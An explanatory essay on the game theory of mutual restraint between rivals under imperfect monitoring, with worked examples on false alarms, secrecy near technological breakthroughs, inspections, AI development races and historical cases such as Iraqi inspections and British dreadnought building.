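# Secrecy near technological breakthroughs and the monitoring of mutual restraint

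## Mutual restraint when each side sees the other imperfectly

Mutual restraint is an arrangement in which each of two rivals holds back from a weapon or technology as long as it believes the other is holding back too. No court or police force enforces it, so the only penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying as well. Governments have tried it for large warships and nuclear tests, both with and without treaties, and researchers now propose it for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

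*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, describes a pause in nuclear weapons testing by the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries had no formal agreement to stop testing, and the Americans had no right to inspect Soviet territory. Schelling, an economist then at Harvard, thought the Soviets had probably kept to the pause, apart perhaps from tests that were easy to disguise, but he could not be sure. The pause depended mainly on "the expectation that each will abstain only if the other does".

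That expectation depends on evidence, which a rival can withhold. The stakes are highest with a decisive capability, one that people expect to give its first holder a large and lasting advantage, whether or not it would. Do states and developers conceal more as such a capability comes near? If they do, does the concealment cause restraint to collapse, perhaps because one side suspects cheating that never took place? Game theory cannot settle either question, but it can quantify how much doubt an arrangement can survive.

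### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to comply or cheat. The table gives one side's payoff for each combination of choices. The other side faces the same table.

| | The rival complies | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| This side complies | 1 | −L |
| This side cheats | 1 + T | 0 |

L is the loss from complying while the rival cheats. T, the temptation, is what a side expects to gain by cheating secretly now instead of continuing to comply. Both are positive, so cheating yields more whatever the rival does. Two players who meet only once will therefore both cheat and get 0, although each would get 1 if both complied. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, models the contest as a single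 round of this general kind, though it notes that a sequence of moves would be more realistic.

With a sequence of moves the sum changes, because a player who cheats today puts tomorrow's payoffs at risk. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, worked out the condition for two states under a "grim trigger": both comply until either one sees the other cheat, and from then on both cheat forever. Compliance pays a state z per unit of time. A cheater collects a larger amount, a, until the rival detects the cheating and responds, which takes a time Δ. After that both sides bear a cost c per unit of time. If the states discount the future at a rate r, the agreement enforces itself when, for each of them,

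r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

So restraint is easier to keep when the states care about the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from it and suffer badly from a breakdown. If detection and response were instantaneous, there would be nothing to gain from cheating at all. (Fearon's own interest lay in a complication. States that care a great deal about the future also have more reason to hold out for better terms, which can delay the agreement in the first place.)

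Mutual restraint requires an open-ended future. If both sides know which round is the last, nothing deters cheating in that round. Since both expect cheating then regardless, nothing deters it in the round before either, and the same applies to every earlier round.

### When an alarm may be false

Fearon's states detect cheating late but with certainty. Most rivals have only imperfect monitoring, meaning that each sees uncertain evidence of the other's conduct and never the conduct itself. Any such piece of evidence, such as a scientific publication, a satellite image or an inspector's report, is called a signal. A signal can produce a false alarm by indicating cheating when the other side has complied, or a missed violation by failing to indicate cheating when it has occurred. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 2011; first published in 1985) lists deliberate misrepresentation,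 poor intelligence, misreading and problems of control among the uncertainties that complicate arms races.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, allow only one of the two monitoring errors, missed violations. A state that arms in secret may escape notice, but a state that complies never sets off an alarm. In their model, a deal is viable when what the arming state would lose if caught, multiplied by its chance of getting caught, exceeds what it could expect to gain from arming. A viable deal has no reason to break down, since nobody cheats and there are no false alarms. For restraint to collapse when nobody has cheated, a model must also allow false alarms.

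The classic model with false alarms concerns business cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes several firms that agree to produce little so that the price stays high. Each could profit by secretly producing more. No firm sees what the others produce, but all see the market price, which drops when a firm overproduces and also when demand happens to be weak. A firm that sees a low price must therefore infer whether demand was weak or a rival secretly produced more, which Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002) call an inference problem in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*.

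The firms deal with this by fixing a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm keeps to its share. If the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a set number of periods, whatever prices do, and then resume the cartel. More generally, a trigger is the rule that sets which signal ends restraint and for how long. The trigger works if the extra profit a firm would make by producing slightly more equals the added probability of a price war times the profit it would lose in one.

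When that balance holds, no firm cheats, and every firm can work out that no firm cheats. The firms therefore know that a low price is due only to weak demand, yet they start the price war anyway. Green and Porter ask why the firms don't ignore the low price, given the cartel's perfect record. They answer that if a cartel were known to ignore low prices, its members would be free to overproduce and would soon do so. No single firm gains by staying out of the price war either, because a firm that holds back alone while the others compete only loses money.

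Green and Porter thought the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s fitted the model. With figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, the price had a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger and starting a ten-week price war, so price wars broke out about once a year. In their account, such price wars helped keep a cartel going, whereas economists had usually interpreted them as a cartel collapsing and re-forming. The price data fit Green and Porter's account but do not show what the railway managers believed about one another.

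States differ from these firms in important ways. The model assumes that the industry is stable over time and that firms know each other's costs well enough to predict each other's behaviour. A government seldom knows what its rival stands to gain by cheating, so an alarm does change its beliefs. The firms also need a trigger they all understand, which Green and Porter assume they agree on explicitly. Two governments in a tacit pause may never have discussed one.

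### A worked example

Suppose each side gets 1 per period under restraint and 0 in every period after a breakdown, and values the next period at 0.9 of the present one. An alarm sounds with probability 60% if one side cheats, but also with probability 5% if both comply. Both sides hear any alarm, and it ends restraint for good.

Call the value of being in the arrangement V. A side that complies gets 1 now and has a 95% chance of still being in the arrangement next period:

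V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 1 / 0.145 ≈ 6.9.

A side that cheats once gets 1 + T now, but its chance of reaching the next period with restraint intact falls from 95% to 40%. Its payoff is 1 + T + 0.9 × 0.40 × V. Complying is at least as good as long as

T ≤ 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.05) × 6.9 ≈ 3.4.

Restraint therefore holds as long as the temptation to cheat is worth no more than 3.4 periods of ordinary compliance. With perfect monitoring, V would be 10 and the limit would be 9, so the two kinds of error together cut the limit by more than half. False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. They reduce V, which is what a cheater has to lose, and they narrow the gap between the 60% chance of an alarm after cheating and the 5% chance after compliance. If those chances were equal, the alarm would deter nobody, because cheating would not make the loss any more likely.

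At 5% per period, the arrangement lasts an average of 1 / 0.05 = 20 periods, and it is more likely than not to be over by the fourteenth. As long as the temptation stays under 3.4, neither side ever cheats, so every ending comes from a false alarm. Ignoring alarms would not save the arrangement because, as in the cartel, any temptation above zero would be enough to make a side cheat if there were no penalty.

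Real governments also draw conclusions from an alarm, whereas the example so far treats it only as an automatic trigger. A side that initially sees a 10% chance that its rival is cheating should raise that estimate after an alarm to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. If the rival has complied, this suspicion is false. A more anxious government can come to suspect a compliant rival without any alarm, merely because reassurance it expected has not arrived.

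The obvious remedy is to demand stronger proof before ending restraint. The next table shows the effect, assuming that the evidence is a single score, that scores follow a bell curve, and that cheating raises them. The sides choose how high the score must be to count as an alarm.

| Standard of proof | False alarms | Missed violations | Value of restraint | Largest temptation withstood | Average life in periods |
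|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 15% | 19% | 4.3 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Baseline | 5% | 40% | 6.9 | 3.4 | 20 |
| Strict | 1% | 67% | 9.2 | 2.6 | 100 |

With a temptation of 2, all three standards deter cheating, and the strict one is best because restraint lasts five times as long as under the baseline. With a temptation of 3, the strict standard misses so many violations that cheating is worthwhile, so the sides have to use the baseline and accept its more frequent false alarms. With a temptation of 4, no standard in the table deters cheating. A near breakthrough may both raise the temptation and make the evidence worse.

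A milder penalty involves a similar trade-off. If an alarm suspends restraint for ten periods instead of ending it, the value of the arrangement rises to 7.7, but the largest temptation it withstands drops to 2.5. The game theorist David Pearce argued in 1992 that combining lighter punishment with a wider set of triggering signals generally loses efficiency, because the wider set separates good behaviour from bad less well (quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986*, 2010). The parties can also ask less of each other. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, Porter (1981) found that even the best-designed cartel lets its members produce more than the amount that would maximize their joint profit in a single period. Noisier demand never lowers that output and may raise it. The equivalent for an arms limit would be a higher ceiling, which both sides would be less tempted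 to break.

Changing the standard of proof only trades false alarms for missed cheating, or the reverse. Fresh evidence can reduce the harm from both. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seek such evidence when they check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group gave the agency provisional figures in 1977 for the chances of detecting a diversion and of raising a false alarm. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines an anomaly as a condition that "might result from diversion", and inspectors look for innocent explanations of a discrepancy before they conclude that material is missing. Suppose a follow-up inquiry after each alarm in the worked example cleared four out of five innocent sides and one cheater in ten. False alarms would fall to 1% and detection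 only to 54%. The arrangement would then last 100 periods on average and withstand a temptation of 4.4.

Such an inquiry usually needs the suspect's help, and the suspect may have honest reasons to refuse. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off: the access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected side. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack it. Where that danger is severe, a state falls back on unilateral monitoring, which means gathering intelligence without the other side's help, by satellites, sensors or spies. Cost also limits monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a pause in AI development by the United States and China, and finds that the pause can last only while each country's gain from it at least covers the cost of enough monitoring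 to make secret progress unattractive.

### Public and private signals

In the worked example, both sides hear the same alarm, which makes it a public signal. The market price in Green and Porter's cartel and a published scientific paper are also public signals. A spy's report is a private signal, because only one side sees it. So when a rival stops publishing, the other side has less evidence, and much of what remains is private.

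Private signals make restraint harder to organise. If each side in the example has its own independent source with a 5% rate of false alarms, and either one's alarm ends restraint, then the chance of a false alarm in any period rises to 9.75% and the average life of the arrangement falls to about ten periods. Private signals also make the threat to end restraint harder to carry out. After a public alarm, both sides stop complying because neither wants to comply alone. After a private alarm, the side that saw it knows that its rival has noticed nothing and is probably still complying, so it has a strong reason to dismiss the alarm as noise and keep a beneficial arrangement going. But if it always does that, its rival can cheat freely. If it acts on the alarm, the rival sees restraint end for no visible reason and may take that for cheating. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games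 with Private Monitoring*, attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to the players' lack of shared information.

A government could make its private signal public, but Coe and Vaynman note that disclosure may make the next violation harder to catch, since the rival learns how it was found out. They also note that evidence that one party has cheated may weaken the others' reasons to comply.

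Cooperation can survive noisy evidence. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory with perfect information, noisy public signals and noisy private signals. Players kept cooperating in all three versions, and they were more lenient when the signals were noisy, which made up for part of the damage. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2013), in *Perfect Versus Imperfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, proved that players can sometimes do better with imperfect private monitoring than with perfect monitoring; a player who is unsure of the current situation may also be unable to pick the best moment to cheat. But too much leniency in a laboratory loses a player only a little money, and a government that expects its rival's next undetected violation to be decisive has much less room to be lenient.

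## Why a near breakthrough can raise secrecy and temptation together

The worked example treated the temptation to cheat and the quality of the evidence as fixed, but a near breakthrough is likely to change both. When a decisive capability looks close, a side can expect to gain more from a secret violation. Both cheating and honest sides also have more reason to hide their work, which makes the evidence poorer.

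### Reasons to conceal

The simplest reason for secrecy is to protect a lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that even a proof of concept can increase competition. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities, which most maps left out and ordinary citizens could not enter.

Secrecy also keeps others from stepping in before the work is finished. From 1971, South Africa pursued nuclear weapons through what the political scientist Vipin Narang calls a hidden strategy, putting secrecy ahead of speed. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had added five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but outsiders did not know how far the programme had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this uncertainty is why rivals did not start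 their own programmes and why the international response stayed moderate. A company that expects a regulator to intervene has a similar reason to keep quiet.

The fear of intervention should be strongest shortly before success, because a half-built weapon deters nobody and may provoke an attack. The owner of a working weapon usually wants people to know about it, so Coe and Vaynman assume that a successful effort to arm becomes public at once.

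A third motive is to save a surprise for the moment when it counts most. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, saw the same problem behind double agents, cracked codes and secret weapons. Using such a resource risks exposing it, so its owner must choose between using it now and keeping it for something more important. In his model the best policy is to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold. Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, apply the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. In slightly different notation, they value such a resource at

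R = p × G / [(1 − w × P) + p × w × (P − Q)].

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, G is the average gain from using the resource when they do, and w is the weight on the next period. P is the chance that the resource still works next period if its owner doesn't use it, and Q is the chance that it still works after use.

Suppose the stakes are set by the roll of a die, with w and P at 0.9 and Q at 0.45. If the six faces are worth 1 to 6, the owner does best to use the resource on any roll of three or more. If they are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner does best to wait for a five or a six. The owner therefore keeps the resource hidden longer when the stakes of important events are much higher than those of ordinary ones.

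In quiet years, therefore, a rival holding a capability in reserve looks the same as one that has none. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. A rival's clean record early in a technology's development is weak evidence of how it will behave in the final months. But the wait can be short. If a rival may soon make the same discovery, P is low and the owner should act at once. Axelrod and Iliev interpret Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, this way because it relied on four unpatched software flaws, which gave its makers reason to use it soon.

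*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models the same choice for a firm that has found a cheaper way to make its product and faces a competitor that can copy whatever it discloses. A patent offers only a chance of damages in court, but disclosure can still help the firm, because a competitor that learns how cheaply the firm can produce will cut its own output. The firm patents a small improvement and discloses all of it, and the competitor does not copy. With a larger improvement, the firm patents and discloses only part, and the competitor copies that part and in effect pays for a licence through expected damages. If patent protection is weak and the improvement is very large, the firm skips the patent and relies mainly on secrecy. Consistent with the model, surveys that Anton and Yao cite found that American firms left many patentable inventions unpatented and rated secrecy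 above patents as a way to profit from their inventions.

No court awards damages between rival states, so weak protection is the relevant case. But in this model, firms with different costs disclose different amounts, so the competitor can always work out from the disclosure how far ahead the firm is, and only the know-how stays hidden. A government has no comparable way to calculate what a rival that discloses little has achieved.

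Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model something closer to a race for a breakthrough. Two firms must solve a first stage, which may be impossible, before they can work on a second. A firm that solves the first stage can announce it and collect a reward, but then its rival can start on the second stage too. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm discloses an early success, withholds a later one, and gives up if it goes long enough without success. It withholds a late success because the rival is close to giving up, and an announcement would keep the rival in the race. In one numerical example, the firms switch from disclosure to secrecy at time 0.10 and quit at 0.29. When research costs less, they switch at 1.35 and quit at 1.54, so the secretive phase lasts 0.19 in both cases.

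In this model, secrecy depends on how discouraged the rival is, and only indirectly on how near the final product is. Song and Zhao also describe work by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which the order is reversed, with researchers withholding a result while it matures and disclosing it later. These models therefore don't establish a general rule that secrecy grows towards the end, though there is some historical evidence for one. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023) quotes two studies of industries whose firms had once shared their discoveries. In both accounts, sharing faded and private research took over as the technology became less uncertain.

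### Reasons to reveal

A weapon deters only those who know about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as examples of states discouraging rivals by showing what they could do. Firms do this too. Ford disclosed a great deal about its moving assembly line, and Anton and Yao suggest that it did so partly to show competitors how cheaply it could build cars.

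Inventors also disclose to attract investors or partners, who usually have to be shown something and want to know how large the inventor's advantage is. Prestige favours disclosure too, since credit tends to go to whoever announces first. In Song and Zhao's race, a firm that withholds its discovery risks having to split the reward with a rival that has made the same one.

For mutual restraint, the most important motive is reassurance. A side that complies wants its rival to know it. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can usually prove it is not arming by letting the other side look. The leader in a technology can also offer information in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

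A side has reason to show what it can do, because this helps it deter rivals, win funding and gain prestige. But a demonstration of capability is poor evidence of compliance, and it can even be a violation, as a hydrogen bomb test would be during a test moratorium. Only the need to reassure rivals gives a side reason to prove that it is not doing something, and that proof usually requires far more access than a single demonstration. As a breakthrough approaches, each side may therefore know little about whether the other is complying, even after hearing a lot about its achievements.

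### The worked example under secrecy

In the baseline example an alarm sounds 60% of the time after cheating and 5% of the time after compliance, and restraint withstands a temptation of 3.4 periods of ordinary compliance. Suppose both sides now become more secretive. Each catches only 50% of violations. False alarms rise to 10%, because an observer with less information can explain fewer oddities away. The value of the arrangement falls to

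V = 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.90) = 1 / 0.19 ≈ 5.3,

and complying is at least as good as cheating only if

T ≤ 0.9 × (0.50 − 0.10) × 5.3 ≈ 1.9.

Most of the drop in the limit comes from the increase in false alarms. That increase alone would lower the limit to 2.4, while the fall in detection alone would lower it to 2.8. Even if nobody cheats, restraint also ends sooner, after ten periods on average instead of twenty.

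Now let the approaching breakthrough double the temptation from 1.5 to 3.

| | Temptation of 1.5 | Temptation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added secrecy (limit 3.4) | Restraint holds | Restraint holds |
| After the added secrecy (limit 1.9) | Restraint holds | Restraint collapses |

Restraint survives an increase in secrecy or temptation alone, but not both together. Changing the standard of proof would not prevent this. If the evidence is a bell-curve score, as in the earlier table, even the best standard raises the limit only to about 1.95, which is still too low. To maintain restraint, the two sides would need better evidence or a smaller temptation.

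This collapse can happen without either side making a mistake. Each side can correctly work out that the other would now gain by cheating. This differs from a collapse caused by false alarms, in which both sides were complying, although the two kinds of collapse may look alike from outside.

Restraint may also collapse early if both sides expect it to collapse later. Suppose the evidence is still good and the temptation is still 1.5, but each period has a 20% chance of starting the final, secretive phase, when restraint ends. The value of the arrangement drops to 3.2 and the limit to about 1.25, which is below the temptation, so both sides start cheating immediately. If the chance were 10%, the limit would be 1.9 and restraint would hold for the time being.

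As a partial remedy, Axelrod suggested that negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages so that the stakes stay fairly even and no single moment is especially good for breaking it. This suits a staged withdrawal of troops but is harder to arrange for a technology whose last step is worth more than all the earlier ones.

### Suspicion, alarms and silence

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a government should suspect its rival. Suppose that before the breakthrough looked close, a government saw a 5% chance that its rival was cheating, and that it now sees a 20% chance. With the poorer evidence, its suspicion after a period without an alarm should be

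0.20 × 0.50 / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 12%,

and after an alarm it should be

0.20 × 0.50 / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 56%.

The table separates the effect of the evidence from the effect of the prior, which is how likely the government thought cheating was before it looked at any evidence.

| Evidence | Prior chance of cheating | Suspicion after no alarm | Suspicion after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
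| Better (60% and 5%) | 5% | 2% | 39% |
| Better (60% and 5%) | 20% | 10% | 75% |
| Poorer (50% and 10%) | 5% | 3% | 21% |
| Poorer (50% and 10%) | 20% | 12% | 56% |

Poorer evidence makes an alarm less informative. With the prior held at 5%, it lowers the suspicion after an alarm from 39% to 21%. The rise from 39% to 56% therefore comes entirely from the higher prior.

Secrecy can also raise the prior indirectly. A government that does not know how tempted its rival is must estimate the probability that the temptation exceeds the limit. When secrecy lowers the limit from 3.4 to 1.9, that probability rises, because more of the rivals the government might be facing would find cheating worthwhile, even if the actual rival has not changed.

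Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's cartel, a government can have real doubts about whether its rival is cheating. The firms know that nobody has cheated, so their prior probability of cheating is zero and no alarm can raise it. A government with a prior of 20% may end restraint because it believes its rival is cheating, even without an alarm.

How much doubt a side can tolerate depends on what it stands to lose. As a rough test, restraint is still worthwhile if the chance that the rival is honest, times the value of restraint with an honest rival, exceeds the chance that the rival is cheating, times the total loss from being overtaken. With the better evidence, a 5% prior probability of cheating and no alarm, a side can accept a possible loss worth about 310 periods of ordinary compliance. With the poorer evidence and a 20% prior, the figure is 38. After an alarm, it is about 4. If a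 decisive capability is at stake, the feared loss might well exceed 38 periods' worth.

Fear on one side can also increase fear on the other. A side that knows its rival is close to abandoning restraint has a reason to abandon it first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied a military version of this spiral and asked whether it could trap two rational players who both understood it.

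In a secretive period, a government's only evidence is often its rival's silence, and how suspicious that silence is depends on how often honest sides are silent too. Suppose a cheat never publishes its research and an honest side is silent 10% of the time. An observer who initially puts the probability that its rival is cheating at 5% should raise it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or 34%, after observing silence. If honest sides are silent half the time, the figure is 10%. If they are always silent, it stays at 5%, because silence no longer distinguishes them from cheats. A cheat can then hide among honest sides, and an honest side has lost an easy way to show its honesty, since under these assumptions a single publication would have cleared it.

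False suspicion is most likely during the transition, when honest sides may stop publishing for their own reasons while observers still judge them by the old habits. An observer who wrongly believes that only one honest side in ten is silent will estimate a 34% chance that a silent rival is cheating, when the correct figure is 5%. This error can occur even when no alarm has sounded and nobody has cheated. Observers who are used to universal silence run the opposite risk of not noticing when it begins to hide a violation.

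### The condition for a deal without inspections

The worked example has two identical sides. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state (B) may arm in secret and another (A) watches it. Their Proposition 2 gives the exact condition for a deal in which B admits no inspectors and A relies on unilateral monitoring:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − U) − k.

| Symbol | Meaning | Likely effect of a near breakthrough |
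|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on the next period compared with the present one | None directly |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret effort gives B the new weapon | Rises |
| τ | Chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded | Falls if B becomes more secretive |
| S | What A and B together gain from the deal compared with its breakdown | Rises if breakdown would mean a costlier conflict |
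| W | What B could expect from a conflict once it has the weapon | Rises |
| U | What B receives if A catches it and the deal ends | Uncertain |
| k | What one period of secret effort costs B | Uncertain |

The right side is B's temptation, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. The chance of success, λ, also appears on the left because A can see when B's effort succeeds and then stops rewarding B for compliance.

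Faster arming therefore increases both sides of the inequality. If the other terms stay the same, it makes a deal harder whenever W − U is larger than (1 − τ) × S, as one would expect for a decisive capability.

As an illustration, suppose the whole dispute is worth 10 and a conflict would leave A with 5 and B with 4, so that S is 1 and U is 4. Let δ be 0.9 and k be 0.3. If λ is 0.1, τ is 0.3 and W is 8, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.06, so a deal is possible. Near a breakthrough, λ might be 0.2, τ 0.1 and W 9. The left side is then 0.25 and the right side is 0.60, so no deal is possible. In this example, faster arming alone would be barely enough to prevent a deal (0.40 against 0.42), while the drop in detection alone would not (0.17 against 0.06).

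Coe and Vaynman conclude from the condition that a state already skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring, because a covert effort would succeed sooner. They also conclude that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because cheating on the ban would change the balance of power more.

The model can explain why two states never reach a deal, or why a near breakthrough might make an existing deal unworkable. It cannot explain why a deal would collapse over innocent behaviour, because it has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say in a note that a modest chance of false alarms would not change the results qualitatively, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as that chance rises, because a state that complies might be punished anyway.

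Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they can also reveal secrets that A could exploit. Without this transparency–security trade-off, if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. A workable deal needs enough openness to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather use what its inspectors learn to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. A near breakthrough raises the amount of openness needed to deter B. It may also lower the amount that is safe, if B's most valuable secrets are in the same buildings as the restricted work.

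An honest state may have weaknesses to hide as well as strengths. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because they might reveal that some of its stocks had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. In the model's appendix, Coe and Vaynman make the general point that when there is no deal, B stays closed to protect its position in a possible conflict, even though A already knows that B will arm.

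Negotiators can sometimes find a technical way to avoid the trade-off between transparency and security. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States developed a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the others. New sensing technology will not always help. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* summarises a seminar in which Vaynman examined where tools such as very small satellites might make arms control more transparent but also expose more of what a state needs to protect.

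### Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Yet for years it obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

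Almost all the obstructed visits were to places connected with Saddam's protection. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. In captured recordings of his meetings, senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

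Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might have had another motive. If a disarmed Iraq was about as likely to block those visits as an armed one, the obstruction should have changed nobody's estimate. But American officials already thought hidden weapons likely, and they had good reason. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. By 2002 American intelligence agencies were relying almost entirely on presumption, and they considered Iraq so skilled at concealment that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. Anyone who reasons this way will be almost as suspicious after a period without an alarm as before it.

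Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is hard to accept in full, because a government trying to overthrow Saddam might not have been satisfied by proof that he had disarmed. American suspicion also had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq's disarmament was also imposed on one side, whereas mutual restraint binds both. The case is still strong evidence for the narrower claim that a state with no forbidden weapons can behave for years as if it were hiding some, for reasons its rival largely fails to see.

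### Race models in which less information is safer

Some models of technology races suggest that secrecy can help restraint, contrary to the discussion so far. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also the chance that it avoids a disaster.

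If two teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster and μ is 2, the paper's formulas give a 0% risk of disaster when neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk rises to 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% when both capabilities are public. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if both are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

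The ranking can change if the teams are less hostile. If each team considers a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, and μ is 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extended this model by adding luck. In their version the stronger of two states is likely but not certain to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves its chances. They proved that complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on decisiveness. In the case they plot, with fairly hostile states, public knowledge is safer below a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above it. When a small lead matters little, both states have room to be careful, and they compete less if they discover a wide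 gap between them. But two states that discover they are close cut safety sharply if a small lead almost guarantees victory.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give illustrate both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He could not back this up, but the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The Americans built quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 such missiles while the Soviets had 4. By 1965 they had over 1,000. Secrecy had helped to start a race against a lead that did not exist. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, had a similar effect, but because it showed the Americans a real Soviet lead that they could hope to close. These cases fit the model, but there is only one for each combination of openness and gap, and both races were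 more about speed and numbers than about neglected safety.

These results do not transfer directly to an agreement that must be monitored, because in both models the race is already under way and the teams cannot stay out of it. They decide only how careful to be, so the results apply best where restraint has already failed or never existed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman note that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. The benefit of complete ignorance is also likely to disappear near a breakthrough, because by then each side has a good idea of its own capability.

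The information in these models also concerns a rival's capability, whereas an agreement depends on knowing whether the rival is complying. Ideally, each side could verify the other's compliance without learning anything about its capability, as with the sensor at the missile factory. This is rarely possible in research. A laboratory that opens its records to prove that it has held back may also show its rival how close their capabilities are, and in that case the warning from the race models does apply.

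In the worked example, such a discovery might raise the temptation from 1.5 to 3. Restraint would survive this increase if the same openness kept the evidence good. The danger arises when a side knows that its rival is close but cannot see what the rival is doing. Selective disclosure, in which each side advertises its achievements and hides its conduct, can produce this situation.

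## Suspected secret battleship building: Germany in 1908–09 and Japan in 1934–38

Britain twice suspected a rival of building battleships in secret, even though battleships should be easy to monitor because they are enormous and take years to build. In 1909 it feared that Germany would overtake it in modern battleships by 1912, which turned out to be largely wrong. In 1938 Britain, the United States and France correctly suspected that Japan was building ships above the limit in the naval treaties, but the ships were much larger than they thought. Neither Germany nor Japan was breaking an agreement in force, because Germany had never promised to limit its fleet and Japan had left the treaties before it laid down the ships.

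### HMS Dreadnought and Britain's cuts

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually carried four, and whose steam turbines made it faster. Other navies began to build similar ships, which became known as dreadnoughts, and Britain's large fleet of older battleships started to lose its value. In a debate of 29 March 1909, printed in the official record of Parliament, Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909), the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, said the older ships would still count for a good deal if Britain had 16 dreadnoughts and its rivals 13, but for much less at 24 against 21. Germany could therefore threaten the lead Britain had built up over decades if it just kept pace in building dreadnoughts from 1906 onwards.

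By 1909 dreadnoughts were no secret, so Britain's scare that year was about how quickly Germany could build more of them, not about a new invention.

Britain had meanwhile cut its own programme. An earlier government had planned four large armoured ships a year, but the Liberals, who took office in December 1905, laid down three, three and two in successive years. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told the Commons in July 1909 that the government had hoped its example would persuade other countries to build less, according to Hansard. Germany laid down one, five and five over the same three years.

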